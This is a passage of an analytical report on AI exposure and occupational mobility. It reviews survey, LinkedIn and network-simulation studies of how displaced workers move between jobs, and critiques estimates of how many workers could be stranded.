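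Brazilian workers who change jobs can lose benefits as well as pay. About 42% of the country's workers are informal, meaning they have no registered contract and no access to benefits such as unemployment insurance. Fewer than 20% of formal workers who changed occupation without becoming unemployed ended up in informal jobs. Among those who were unemployed in between, the share was typically 30% to 40%, and it reached 50% for some who moved from exposed to low-exposure jobs.

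These results depend on occupation codes, and the Brazilian codes look unreliable. According to the survey, 34% of Brazilian workers changed occupation in a single quarter, compared with 11.9% of British workers. Nearly all of the Brazilian workers who changed occupation stayed with the same employer. Cazzaniga and colleagues considered coding errors as an explanation, but found that Brazil still had more mobility when they used broader occupation groups, where they expected fewer errors. However, Carrillo-Tudela and colleagues' results show that errors are common between broad groups too.

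In Brazil, 34% of people were recorded in a different occupation after three months, and only 39% after a year. If a third had really changed occupation every quarter, most should have had a different one a year later. Coding errors would produce this pattern, because they are about as likely to give someone different occupations in interviews three months apart as in interviews a year apart. Some Brazilians may also have switched back and forth. The survey identifies households but not individuals, so the researchers had to match people between quarters by characteristics such as age and sex. A few of the apparent occupation changes may therefore involve two different people.

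If most of the recorded moves are false, the 40% who went from low- to high-complementarity jobs partly reflects how often coders confuse clerks with managers. The actual pay gain from moving may be larger than the measured gain, which would include people who never moved.

### How large is the mobility trap?

American data seem bleaker. Song, Brand and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap* that workers who leave exposed, declining occupations are 5.2 times as likely to enter another declining occupation as a growing one. They call this a "mobility trap".

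The study used the CPS recall question from 2018 to 2024. It kept people whose previous occupation had an exposure score above 0.5 on the 2023 ratings, with tasks that need added software given full credit. It then sorted occupations by BLS's ten-year projections. "Growing" occupations are roughly those BLS expected to grow faster than the average occupation. "Declining" occupations are those it expected to shrink by at least 1% or 2%, depending on the year, and "stable" occupations are those in between.

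The paper also gives the share of people who made each type of move. The table converts these shares into percentages of the people who left each type of occupation, and its last column applies the calculation behind the 5.2 to all three groups.

| People leaving | Went to declining | Went to stable | Went to growing | Model's ratio of declining to growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declining occupations | 38% | 34% | 28% | 5.2 |
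| Stable occupations | 23% | 47% | 29% | 3.4 |
| Growing occupations | 18% | 33% | 50% | 1.9 |

People who left declining occupations were about 1.4 times as likely to enter another declining occupation as a growing one (38% against 28%). A statistical model that adjusts for the size of each destination occupation and for workers' characteristics gives odds of 2.44 for entering a declining occupation rather than a stable one, and 0.47 for entering a growing occupation rather than a stable one. Dividing 2.44 by 0.47 gives odds of 5.2 for entering a declining occupation rather than a growing one.

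A note in the paper describes 2.44 and 0.47 as comparisons with workers who left stable occupations, but the model's coefficients show that they are comparisons with stable destinations. Their ratio is 5.2 for workers leaving declining occupations, and the same calculation gives 3.4 for workers leaving stable ones. Workers leaving declining occupations therefore favour declining destinations about 1.5 times as strongly as workers leaving stable occupations do (5.2 ÷ 3.4).

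The last row of the table shows why the ratio is a poor guide to where people move. Half of those who left a growing occupation entered another growing one and only 18% entered a declining one, yet the model's ratio favours declining occupations by 1.9 to 1. Part of the reason is that the model adjusts for size. Growing occupations have about twice as many jobs as declining ones, so the model predicts more moves into them, and any shortfall is counted as a barrier. The rest probably comes from how the model handles workers' characteristics, which makes the ratio apply to one particular type of worker.

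The raw shares support a weaker version of the trap. Workers who left declining occupations were 15 percentage points more likely than those who left stable ones to end up in a declining occupation, but they were almost as likely to move to a growing one (28% against 29%). About 10.1% of workers in declining occupations changed occupation in a year, the same as in stable occupations and only slightly more than the 9.5% in growing ones.

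Even the 38% may be too high. When people report a new employer or new duties, coders classify the old and new jobs separately and tend to confuse similar occupations. A secretary who takes the same job at another firm could appear to have become a data entry keyer, which would count as a move from one declining occupation to another. Song and colleagues chose the March recall question to avoid the errors in linked interviews and cite Kambourov and Manovskii in support, but Kambourov and Manovskii found the March data noisy too. Song and colleagues' yearly mobility rate is also at least double the 2% to 5% that vom Lehn and colleagues got from recall questions for 2018. Vom Lehn and colleagues dropped answers that statisticians had filled in for people who didn't respond, which may explain some of the difference.

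Song and colleagues also looked at pay, counting a move as upward if the new occupation's median pay was at least 5% higher. For white workers aged 35 to 56 with a high school diploma, they estimated that 30% of moves from one declining occupation to another were upward. The other 70% includes moves to occupations with similar pay as well as lower pay. Moves from declining to growing occupations were upward 43% of the time.

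People who left declining occupations were more likely to move up (41%) than people who left growing ones (31%). Declining occupations pay less, about $50,000 on average compared with $71,000 in growing ones, so people leaving them have more better-paid occupations to move into. All of these figures use the median pay of each occupation, so an experienced secretary who takes a junior job in a better-paid occupation could count as moving up while earning less.

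Moving to a declining occupation can also be reasonable. The handbook for 2020 to 2030 projected a 10% fall in the number of computer programmers, but also about 9,700 openings a year. Median pay in the occupation was $89,190. A worker who found one of these jobs would still count as stranded, but she would be much better off than someone who found no work.

The label "declining" is also a forecast, which may turn out to be wrong and doesn't explain why BLS expects a fall. Song and colleagues describe the restructuring as "AI-accelerated" and date it from 2018, when the type of model behind today's chatbots began to spread, but their study is better evidence about declining office jobs than about AI. They used surveys from 2018, 2020, 2022 and 2024, and three of those four came before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They also excluded workers in less exposed occupations, so their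 data can't show whether meat packers or foundry workers, whose occupations are shrinking for other reasons, face the same pattern.

### Skills on LinkedIn and moves to less exposed work

Carpanelli, Duszynski and Stephany (2026), in *Navigating the skill diversity frontier*, used the skills that individuals list on LinkedIn, which can differ between two secretaries whom a study grouping people by occupation would treat alike. Their sample was about 2.4 million Americans who had listed at least five skills before 2022. They measured each person's mix of skills between 2020 and 2022, then recorded job changes from 2023 to 2025. Of the three studies, only this one mostly covers the period after ChatGPT appeared.

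Carpanelli and colleagues first looked at which of 16,753 skills tend to appear on the same profiles, and used an algorithm to sort them into 12 domains, such as finance or healthcare. They then scored each person on three measures. Specialisation is high when someone's skills are mostly narrow ones that build on broader ones, as machine learning builds on statistics. Diversity is the effective number of domains that a person's skills cover:

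diversity = exp(−Σ p ln p)

where p is the share of her skills in each domain. A secretary with nine skills in administration and one in finance scores 1.4. If her ten skills were split equally between the two domains, she would score 2.

The frontier score divides a person's diversity by the highest diversity among people with a similar level of specialisation. A secretary with a diversity of 1.4 has a frontier score of 0.28 if the highest diversity in her group is 5. This is meant to make the comparison fairer, since neither a pure specialist nor a pure generalist can cover many domains.

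People with more diverse skills were more likely to make a sideways move into a role with lower AI exposure. One standard deviation more diversity raised the probability by about 0.1 percentage points, from a base that looks like around 4% in the paper's charts. The coefficient for the frontier score is 0.8 points, apparently for going from the bottom of the scale to the top. The difference associated with diversity is statistically significant because the regressions include 1.6 million people, but it is far too small to identify who would be stranded.

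Carpanelli and colleagues write that people near the frontier are the most likely to pick up AI skills, such as prompting, but this main conclusion doesn't match their regressions. The raw averages rise with the frontier score, yet the relationship became slightly negative after they adjusted for factors such as age, industry and the number of skills listed. More specialised people adopted AI skills more often.

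People with more diverse skills tended to be in lower-paid occupations than specialists. The researchers defined a "sideways" move as one to a similar level of seniority, and they had no data on individual wages. Some people who moved to less exposed work may therefore have taken a pay cut, in which case they might still count as stranded.

Carpanelli and colleagues acknowledge that their LinkedIn data also overrepresent highly skilled people who are active online, and that people may list skills to impress employers. They controlled for how often users had previously updated their profiles, because adding a skill to a profile isn't the same as learning it. A secretary with no profile, or with only three skills listed, isn't in the sample.

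### From chosen moves to forced ones

None of these studies identifies people who lost their jobs involuntarily. At most, they separate people who were unemployed between jobs from those who went straight to a new one, and the two groups differ in every comparison. People hired from unemployment change occupation more often, and in Germany they also moved further from their old occupations. They did worse on pay in the British and Brazilian data, and in Brazil they were more likely to lose formal status. Some unemployed people quit their last job, so the difference between forced and chosen moves may be larger still. A matrix made mostly of direct moves is therefore likely to overstate displaced workers' pay and understate how far they move from their old occupations.

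Records of job changes also reflect moves people made while jobs that AI might eliminate were still available. Cazzaniga and colleagues faced this problem when estimating the effect of AI on lifetime earnings. In one of their scenarios, 20% of exposed, low-complementarity jobs disappear, and half of the displaced workers find high-complementarity or low-exposure jobs. To divide these workers between the two groups, the researchers used the past moves of graduates in Brazil, 40% of whom had gone to high-complementarity jobs and 10% to low-exposure ones. They excluded the half who had taken another low-complementarity job and rescaled the rest, so 80% of the re-employed graduates go to high-complementarity work.

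This assumes that people who used to move from one vulnerable job to another would be as successful in reaching protected jobs as those who actually did so. Many of the people who reached them had presumably been promoted or had the right qualifications. If the others succeeded half as often, with 40% reaching high-complementarity jobs and 60% going to low-exposure ones, the overall share reaching high-complementarity jobs would be 60% instead of 80%. Under the original assumption, the scenario lowers expected lifetime earnings by 2.6% for Brazilian graduates and 3.1% for Brazilians without degrees. The losses would be larger if the others succeeded half as often.

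Past job changes are much better evidence that workers can make a move than that they can't. If 28% of the people who left declining occupations entered growing ones, employers in growing occupations do hire people from declining ones. A move that few people have made may be possible but unpopular.

Records of job changes are also more informative about young workers than about older ones. Song and colleagues' sample figures imply that about 13% of workers aged 35 or under changed occupation in a year, compared with about 8% of those aged 56 to 65. Older workers who chose to move may have had an unusually good reason or offer, so their success doesn't show how others their age would do if they had to move.

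A separate matrix for displaced workers would be better, but surveys include too few of them to fill it, and it would still leave out anyone who never found another job. Suppose 100 secretaries lose their jobs and 40 of them are working in a different occupation a year later. If 11 of those 40 are in growing occupations, the matrix shows a success rate of 28%, but the rate for all 100 secretaries is 11%.

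## Simulating displacement on a mobility network

A transition matrix can show that some secretaries have become office managers, but not what happens when secretaries, sales clerks and data entry keyers all apply for those jobs in the same year. To estimate that, researchers treat the matrix as an occupational mobility network, with occupations as points and past moves as weighted links. They simulate people who lose their jobs and apply for new ones in linked occupations.

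*Occupational mobility and automation* (del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues, 2021) presents a model of this kind for 464 American occupations, which others have since extended. It simulates 1.5 million workers who all follow the same few rules. Most of the numbers used in the model appear in an earlier version of the paper, *Automation and occupational mobility* (del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues, 2019).

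### The rules of the model

The researchers took the links from the monthly interviews of the Current Population Survey between January 2010 and January 2017 and turned them into a transition matrix. Many people who change jobs stay in the same line of work, so each occupation also has a link to itself, with a weight of 0.55. The links to other occupations share the remaining 0.45. If 60% of the secretaries who changed occupation became office managers, the link from secretary to office manager has a weight of 0.27 (0.45 × 0.6).

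For every occupation, the model keeps count of the people in work, the vacancies, and the unemployed people who last worked there. It moves forward in steps of 6.75 weeks, and four things happen in each step:

1. Some workers lose their jobs.
2. Employers open new vacancies.
3. Every unemployed worker sends one application.
4. Every vacancy with applicants takes one of them at random. The other applicants stay unemployed.

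In each step, 1.6% of the workers in every occupation lose their jobs through ordinary turnover, and employers open vacancies equal to 1.2% of the occupation's workforce. The researchers also set a target for the number of jobs employers want in each occupation. In each step, employers close 16% of the gap between the actual number and this target by cutting workers or opening vacancies.

Suppose employers have 1,000 secretaries and want only 900. In the first step, about 16 lose their jobs through turnover and about 16 more because of the cut. Employers also open 12 secretarial vacancies, because ordinary hiring continues even in a shrinking occupation.

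Unemployed workers choose where to apply according to past moves and current vacancies. The share of applications that go from occupation i to occupation j is

q_ij = v_j × A_ij ÷ Σ_l (v_l × A_il)

where v is the number of vacancies, A is the weight of the link, and the sum covers every occupation l that the worker could apply to. The table works this out for 100 unemployed secretaries with three possible destinations. The numbers are invented.

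| Destination | Link weight | Vacancies | Weight × vacancies | Share of applications | Applicant's chance of a job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another secretarial job | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 21% | 42% |
| Office manager | 0.3 | 10 | 3 | 13% | 57% |
| Nursing assistant | 0.2 | 80 | 16 | 67% | 68% |

Nursing assistant has the weakest link but attracts two thirds of the applications, because it has 80 of the 100 vacancies.

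The last column follows from the random matching. If s people apply for v vacancies, employers fill about

v × (1 − e^(−s/v))

of them. About 67 secretaries apply for the 80 nursing posts, and employers fill only 45, because some vacancies get several applicants and others get none. Over all three destinations, 61 of the 100 secretaries find work. The other 39 don't, although there are as many vacancies as applicants. If each later step were the same, about 2 of the original 100 would still be unemployed after four steps, or 27 weeks, which is when American statisticians start to count someone as long-term unemployed.

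### The automation scenario

For the automation scenario, the researchers treated Frey and Osborne's automation probability for each occupation as the share of its working hours that would disappear. They then divided the remaining hours equally among all workers, so that the total number of jobs stayed the same.

Suppose two occupations each have 100 people who work 40 hours a week. Automation removes 70% of the hours in the first and 10% in the second, which leaves 1,200 hours and 3,600 hours. If the 200 people split the remaining hours equally, each works 24 hours a week. The first occupation then needs 50 people and the second needs 150. Under this rule, an occupation gains jobs whenever its score is below the average, even if automation takes some of its work.

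The change follows an S-shaped curve over 30 years, with most of it occurring within about ten. To measure the effect of the links, the researchers also ran the scenario on a network in which anyone could take any job equally easily.

| | Real network | Anyone can take any job |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment before automation | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| Unemployment at its peak | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Long-term unemployment before automation | 2.1% | 1.0% |
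| Long-term unemployment at its peak | 2.6% | Almost unchanged |

Unemployment peaks two percentage points higher on the real network than on the comparison network, but 1.2 points of that gap existed before any automation. Automation adds 1.4 points on the real network and 0.6 on the comparison network. The comparison network is also extreme, because an unemployed cook has the same chance of a surgeon's job as an unemployed surgeon. It provides a lower limit for comparison that no retraining programme could come close to.

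The increase is temporary. Once the change is complete, unemployment on the real network settles at 5.1%, slightly below where it started. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest that the jobs end up in fewer, more closely linked occupations, which makes it easier for workers to find vacancies. To test this, they randomly shuffled the automation scores among occupations, and the lasting fall in unemployment disappeared.

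### Why a job's neighbours matter

If anyone could take any job, two occupations with the same automation score would see the same change in unemployment. On the real network, unemployment can rise in one and fall in the other. Dispatchers and pharmacy aides both have a score of about 0.72, so employers cut the same share of jobs in each. During the automation period, long-term unemployment rises by 21% among dispatchers and falls by 17% among pharmacy aides. The 2019 version of the paper gave a rise of 19% and a fall of about the same size. These are relative changes, so a long-term unemployment rate of 2.0% would become about 2.4% for dispatchers and 1.7% for pharmacy aides.

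Pharmacy aides do better because their links lead to growing occupations. Their own occupation shrinks as much as the dispatchers' does, but those who lose their jobs soon find others. The same is true of statistical technicians, who also have high scores.

The opposite happens to childcare workers and electricians. Their scores are below 0.2, so the number of jobs in both occupations should grow, yet long-term unemployment rises in both. People from shrinking occupations can move into these jobs fairly easily, and more of them arrive than there are extra vacancies.

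In the invented example of the secretaries, suppose that 60 displaced sales clerks also apply for the 80 nursing assistant vacancies. The number of applicants rises from 67 to about 127, and each applicant's chance of a job falls from 68% to 50%. Of the 100 secretaries, 49 find work in the first step instead of 61. If these conditions lasted, between 6 and 7 of the secretaries would still be unemployed after 27 weeks, nearly three times as many as without the clerks. Nursing assistants who lose a job through ordinary turnover face the same competition, even though none of their work has been automated.

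Crowding can take years to appear. In the simulation, unemployment among electricians falls at first as employers open new posts, then rises as people from neighbouring occupations lose their jobs and apply. An adviser who looked only at the early years would think electrical work was safe for displaced workers.

The network's limits on movement hurt low-paid occupations most. Nearly all high-paid occupations do better on the real network than they would if anyone could take any job, presumably because the links protect them from outside applicants. The researchers also simulated a form of retraining by linking occupations where long-term unemployment was rising substantially to occupations with shared work activities where it was falling. This reduced the harm.

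The moves that Song and colleagues recorded support the idea that shrinking occupations tend to be neighbours. But those data show only where people went, so they can't be used to test the model's more surprising prediction, that newcomers make it harder for others to find work in the occupations they enter.

### How far the results depend on the assumptions

The model assumes that the total number of jobs stays constant, so it measures how hard it is to move people between occupations and leaves out any fall in the overall demand for labour. If AI could do 70% of the work in every occupation, no occupation would lose jobs in this scenario, and everyone would work 12 hours a week instead of 40. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that, over the long run, working hours have fallen and unemployment has shown no trend. However, working hours fell over many decades,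 and the scenario puts most of the change into one decade. In the two-occupation example, the working week falls from 40 hours to 24, so hourly pay would have to rise by two thirds to keep weekly pay the same.

The researchers tested this assumption by letting total demand rise or fall by 5%. When it fell, unemployment was higher in every occupation, and the effect was considerable in occupations with low automation scores. A childcare worker's prospects in the main scenario therefore depend on the rest of the economy creating as many jobs as automation destroys.

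The simulation also treats a probability as a share of hours lost. Frey and Osborne estimated a 0.72 probability that computers could do dispatchers' work, and the simulation removes 72% of dispatchers' hours. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues say that the estimates measure neither the likelihood of automation nor the share of jobs lost, and that they used them this way for simplicity. The estimates also explained almost none of the variation in Frank and colleagues' unemployment data.

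The main result depends on which scores the simulation uses. When the researchers repeated it with a rating of how suitable each occupation's tasks are for machine learning, total unemployment did not noticeably rise. Most occupations have similar ratings, so the simulation moves few jobs between them. An occupation's neighbours in the network still affect its unemployment. Machinists and avionics technicians both score 0.70, yet long-term unemployment rises slightly among machinists and falls by more than 20% among avionics technicians. But the link between low pay and harmful network effects disappears.

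The simulation keeps the links between occupations as they were in 2010–2017. Berryman, whose Oxford thesis *An agent-based model of the labour market* (2025) extends the model, considers such a network usable for about ten years, because occupations and the moves between them change. The automation scenario lasts 30 years and is steepest about 15 years in. If the survey happened to find no moves between two occupations, their link is zero, and workers in one never apply to the other, however many vacancies it has. This makes some workers look more trapped than they are, while errors in recording occupations create links that may not exist.

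The weight of 0.55 on staying in the same occupation is also uncertain. The researchers worked backwards from an estimate that 19% of American workers change occupation each year, and assumed that only unemployed people do so:

0.55 = (0.81^(1/7.7) + 0.06 − 1) ÷ 0.06

Here 0.81 is the share of workers who keep their occupation for a year, 7.7 is the number of steps in a year, and 0.06 is the unemployment rate. If only 10% of workers changed occupation each year, the weight would be 0.77, and displaced secretaries would send far more of their applications to other secretarial jobs. Corrected survey data from Carrillo-Tudela and colleagues suggest that about 55% of people hired from unemployment change occupation, which would put the weight nearer 0.45. The model's weight lies between these two values, but using either one instead would change the forecast for a shrinking occupation.

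The model has no wages, so simulated workers take any job they are offered and employers can't raise pay to fill a vacancy. A pharmacy aide who finds a worse-paid job counts as a success. The model's long-term unemployment rate therefore leaves out people who count as stranded in this report because they took a large pay cut or moved to another shrinking occupation.

Berryman adds pay to the model by multiplying each link by a function of the wage in the destination. The effect depends on the function, which Berryman leaves to future work. One option in the thesis is the square of the difference in pay, which would attract a worker to a job that pays $10,000 less as strongly as to one that pays $10,000 more. Berryman also lets employed people look for new jobs and lets everyone send several applications. In a small test version of the model, unemployment rose when employed people also searched,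 and extra applications offset part of the rise.

The model has no geography, so workers can take a job anywhere. The 2019 paper therefore suggests thinking of the results as those of one large city with a labour force of at least 1.5 million. A secretary in a small state capital has fewer kinds of employer to apply to than in such a city. *Skill and spatial mismatches for sustainable development in Brazil* (2025) deals with this by making each point on the network a combination of an occupation and a region. Clerks in two different regions are then separate points, and the links between them depend on how often people have actually moved. Berryman used this version to simulate growth in Brazilian manufacturing and agriculture, and found that a badly managed shift could increase inequality. No one has yet used this version for AI in the United States.

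The network model treats workers as identical. Employers choose among applicants at random, so a 57-year-old secretary has the same chance of being hired as a 25-year-old, and someone unemployed for two years has the same chance as someone who lost her job last month. Carrillo-Tudela and Visschers (2023) built a different model, in which people gain skills specific to their occupation while they work and lose skills while they are unemployed. Each worker decides when to switch occupations by comparing her prospects in her old one with those elsewhere.

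A working version of that paper, *Unemployment and Endogenous Reallocation over the Business Cycle* (2023), compares the model with American data. In both, the longer people are unemployed, the more likely they are to change occupation and the less likely they are to find a job, particularly if they return to their old occupation. In the network model, time out of work has neither effect. The network model therefore probably understates how many people become long-term unemployed, and it can't show which workers in an occupation will.

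### Nobody seems to have tested the forecasts

The researchers chose the turnover rates and the length of each step to match the US Beveridge curve, the relationship between unemployment and vacancies, from 2007 to 2018. They simulated a business cycle as a smooth wave and searched for the values that fitted best. The model reproduces the curve well, including the fact that unemployment is higher in a recovery than in the downturn at the same level of vacancies.

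This is a reasonable way to set up the model, but it provides little evidence about individual occupations, such as dispatchers and pharmacy aides, because a model could match total unemployment while getting every occupation wrong. The researchers acknowledge that they may have fitted the curve too closely. When they set the turnover rates by another method, the exact numbers changed but the overall pattern held. They had no data on how quickly employers close the gap between the number of jobs they have and the number they want, so they tried half and double their value of 16% and got similar results.

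The model's moves between occupations also have a correlation of 0.97 with the moves in the survey. But the researchers built the links from those same moves, so the high correlation mainly shows that the program uses its inputs as intended. They point out that the survey records where people ended up, while the model requires data on where they applied, which nobody observes. An occupation with many vacancies will have hired many people in the past, so multiplying past moves by vacancies may count the vacancies twice.

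No published backtest seems to compare the model's forecasts for individual occupations with the unemployment that followed. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest using the changes in each occupation's employment during past recessions to improve the model, but leave this for later work. A fair test would freeze the links at 2017, enter the actual changes in employment since then as targets, and compare each occupation's predicted unemployment rate with the recorded one. The model would have to beat both a forecast that repeated each occupation's earlier unemployment rate and a version of the model in which anyone can take any job. The second comparison would show whether the links improve the forecast.

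Some of the data needed for a test exist. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) measures unemployment risk by occupation and state over time, but it assigns AI exposure to broad occupation groups. These groups could show whether office workers as a whole did worse than the model predicted. But a test needs to check whether particular safe jobs become crowded, and groups this broad can't separate childcare workers from hairdressers. The paper's title also indicates that exposed jobs were getting worse before ChatGPT, so a test would have to avoid attributing to AI a decline that had already begun.

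Other network models offer some reassurance about the general approach. *The Network Picture of Labor Flow* (2015) links firms instead of occupations and assumes that people who leave a firm look for work only at firms linked to it. The resulting pattern is consistent with the paper's employment records. *Understanding Unemployment in the Era of Big Data* checks a model of flows between employers against individual-level data as well as total unemployment. It shows that a model not checked against individual-level data can lead to seriously wrong policy advice, which is a good reason to be cautious about one checked mainly against the Beveridge curve.

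Dworkin (2019), in *Network-driven differences in mobility and optimal transitions among automatable jobs*, linked occupations by shared skills, knowledge and abilities instead of past moves. In that network, too, the links make automation harder on some sectors and easier on others. This agrees with the main conclusion of del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, so that conclusion isn't entirely a result of errors in the mobility data, although the comparison is only between two models.

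### Generative AI on the network

The scenario behind the famous 6.7% peak uses scores from before generative AI. With recent scores, different workers would be at risk. In the 2025 review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, the Frey and Osborne scores have a correlation of −0.56 with pay, so low-paid occupations tend to have high scores. The correlation for the 2023 language-model scores is +0.42. The finding that the network's structure hurts low-paid workers most may therefore not hold for generative AI.

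The review places AI exposure on a map of American occupations but doesn't simulate any job losses. The map links occupations that share work activities, with more weight on activities that few occupations involve. Management, office and administrative support, and business and finance are the most exposed groups, and all three are in the middle of the map. The review suggests that people in central occupations may find it easier to move because they have links in many directions. But if AI removes many of the central jobs, it may also cut the routes that other workers use to cross the network.

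Under the model's rules, having many links helps a worker only if they lead to occupations with vacancies, so which reading is right for a particular worker seems to depend on where her links lead. If a secretary's links go mainly to bookkeeping, general office work and business support, and employers are cutting those jobs too, she will find few openings despite her many links. If enough of her links lead to healthcare, where employers are hiring, she can move there, though others will be doing the same. The map covers 22 broad groups, so it can't distinguish a medical secretary from a legal one.

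Heck, Muro and colleagues (2026), in *How AI may reshape career pathways to better jobs*, study the career paths of the 70 million American workers who have no four-year degree but have gained skills in other ways. They used past moves, pay and skill similarity to sort occupations into entry-level "Origin" jobs, "Gateway" jobs and better-paid "Destination" jobs. For example, customer service representative is a Gateway job. Receptionists and cashiers move into it, and people leave it to become sales representatives or human resources assistants.

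They then added Anthropic's observed exposure scores and counted an occupation as highly exposed if it was in the top quarter. Nearly 11 million of these workers are in highly exposed Gateway jobs, and 49% of the routes from Gateway to Destination jobs are highly exposed. If a route counts as exposed when the job at either end is in the top quarter, exposure scattered at random would affect 44% of routes (1 − 0.75²), which is not much less than 49%. Heck and colleagues also stress that exposure might help. For example, AI could teach a computer support specialist faster and so make a better job easier to reach.

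Neither study accounts for how many people would use each route at once, and the Egyptian study discussed earlier, *Graph-Based Analysis of AI-Driven Labor Market Transitions*, has the same limitation. If 1,000 displaced clerks could all reach the same 50 vacancies, these studies would count all 1,000 as able to move. A simulation would show the clerks competing for those vacancies. Nobody appears to have published one that combines this network with exposure scores for generative AI, even though both are available.

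Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, provide early evidence on actual job flows since chatbots appeared. They combined the Current Population Survey with government vacancy data and found that the rates at which people find and switch jobs have fallen more for workers with high AI exposure and adoption than for others. The network model could produce part of this difference without any change in its links, since fewer vacancies in exposed occupations would mean fewer hires.

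Ahn and Carollo also found that these workers have become more likely to change what they do within the same job. The model doesn't include such changes. A simulated secretary whose employer gives her new duties is still a secretary with the same links, even if those duties would help her get a different job.

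## Estimates of how many workers would be stranded

To plan retraining, a government needs to know roughly how many workers would be stranded. Several studies estimate this by combining AI exposure with some measure of workers' ability to change jobs, without simulating competition for vacancies. Their results for the United States range from 3.3 million to about 11 million workers, but each study counts something different, and none uses the working definition of a stranded worker.

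### The adaptive capacity index

Manning and Aguirre built an index of "adaptive capacity" for 356 occupations, which cover 95.9% of American workers. It is meant to show who would cope best if AI cost them their jobs. The index combines four measures, each taken for the occupation as a whole:

- Savings: the median worker's net liquid wealth, meaning total wealth minus unsecured debt and any equity in a home, business or vehicle. The index uses the logarithm, so going from $5,000 to $10,000 counts as much as going from $50,000 to $100,000.
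- Skill transferability: how similar the occupation is to all the others, with more weight on large and growing ones.
- Local job density: the number of workers per square mile in the areas where people in the occupation work. This covers all jobs, whatever the occupation.
- Age: the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score.

Only transferability compares one occupation with another. For occupation i it is

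T_i = Σ_j [E_j × s_ij × (1 + g_j)] ÷ Σ_j [E_j × (1 + g_j)]

where E_j is the number of people working in occupation j, g_j is the growth that BLS projects for it from 2024 to 2034, and s_ij is the cosine similarity between the two occupations' O*NET profiles. Before comparing the profiles, Manning and Aguirre convert every rating to a percentile, so that all skills are on the same scale. About 15% of the occupations had no O*NET skill ratings, and for these they estimated the ratings from similar occupations.

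Suppose a secretary could move to only two occupations, a clerical job with a similarity of 0.98 and a care job with a similarity of 0.71. Each employs a million people. BLS expects the clerical job to shrink by 20% and the care job to grow by 20%, so

T = (0.98 × 0.8 + 0.71 × 1.2) ÷ (0.8 + 1.2) = 0.82

The score would be 0.85 if neither job were projected to grow or shrink. If BLS expected the clerical job, the one most like hers, to lose half its posts instead of a fifth, the score would be 0.79. The projections therefore have little effect on the score.

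An average also can't show whether a worker has one good option. If two destinations are weighted equally, a worker with similarities of 0.98 and 0.50 scores 0.74, while a worker with similarities of 0.80 and 0.80 scores 0.80. The first worker scores lower despite having a nearly identical job to move to.

Manning and Aguirre cap extreme values, then express each of the four measures as a number of standard deviations above or below the average. They reverse the sign for age, average the four with equal weights, and rank the occupations from 0 to 1. Equal weighting allows savings to make up for a lack of options, even though savings don't create vacancies. For example, an occupation one standard deviation above average in savings and one below in transferability scores as average if the other two measures are average.

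General secretaries score 0.14, meaning the average secretary has more adaptive capacity than 14% of American workers. A 57-year-old secretary gets the same score as a 25-year-old colleague.

### Ten occupations make up the 6.1 million

Manning and Aguirre used the 2023 scores of Eloundou and colleagues to identify the quarter of workers with the highest AI exposure. Of the 37.1 million workers in that group, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2% of all workers in the sample, are in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, a summary published by Brookings, that about 86% of these workers are women.

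All 6.1 million workers are in ten occupations. General office clerks (2.5 million), general secretaries (1.7 million) and medical secretaries (831,000) make up more than 80% of the total. Because the occupations are so few and so large, the total depends heavily on where the cut-off is set. The table shows the total for three possible cut-offs, based on published employment figures.

| "Low" adaptive capacity means the bottom | Highly exposed workers with low capacity |
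|---|---|
| 20% | 2.3 million |
| 25% | 6.1 million |
| 30% | 7.4 million |

A slightly stricter cut-off would remove all 2.5 million general office clerks, who rank at 22%, from the estimate, while a slightly looser one would add nearly a million receptionists, who rank at 30%.

The count also depends on which occupations are in the sample. Manning and Aguirre's book-chapter version of the paper covers 300 occupations and counts 3.3 million vulnerable workers, or 2.5% of the sample. The difference of 2.8 million could be because general office clerks were no longer classed as vulnerable, or because some vulnerable occupations were left out.

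When Manning and Aguirre measured transferability, age and the overall index in other ways, more exposed workers still tended to have more adaptive capacity, and vulnerable workers were still mostly clerical. This supports the conclusion that clerical workers are the group to worry about, but not any particular estimate of how many are vulnerable.

### Why exposed workers look well prepared

Exposure and adaptive capacity have a correlation of 0.50, from which Manning and Aguirre conclude that the most exposed workers are on average better placed than others to change jobs. But the four components of adaptive capacity contribute unequally to this result. Exposure has a correlation of 0.59 with savings, 0.43 with local density, 0.23 with transferability and 0.15 with the share of older workers.

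One can reproduce the overall correlation from these figures. The index is an average of four standardised measures, with age reversed, so its correlation with exposure is approximately

(0.59 + 0.43 + 0.23 − 0.15) ÷ √(4 + 2 × 0.39) = 0.50

where 0.39 is the sum of the correlations between the components themselves, again with age reversed. The same method shows what happens when one component is left out.

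| Index | Correlation with exposure |
|---|---|
| All four components | 0.50 |
| Without transferability | 0.50 |
| Without density | 0.38 |
| Without savings | 0.30 |
| Without age | 0.57 |

Leaving out transferability doesn't change the reassuring figure of 26.5 million, so the figure mostly reflects that people in exposed occupations tend to have savings and work in dense cities. A software developer with a year's pay in the bank can get through a long job search, but her savings don't show that another job exists for her. Manning and Aguirre cite work by Card and colleagues, who found that severance pay worth two months' earnings let people search for longer but didn't noticeably raise the pay in their next job.

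Transferability does affect how individual occupations rank. By the same arithmetic, its correlation with the final index is about 0.64, close to the 0.67 for savings. The correlation for age is about 0.25, partly because occupations with many older workers also tend to have more savings, which offsets some of the age penalty.

There is strong evidence that older workers fare worse after displacement. *Too fast to adjust* (2026) calculates from US survey data that displaced older workers who found new jobs earned about 74% of their previous weekly pay on average, compared with 92% for prime-age workers and 95% for young ones. These figures leave out people who found no work, and Manning and Aguirre cite research by Farber in which displaced Americans aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to be re-employed than those aged 35 to 44.

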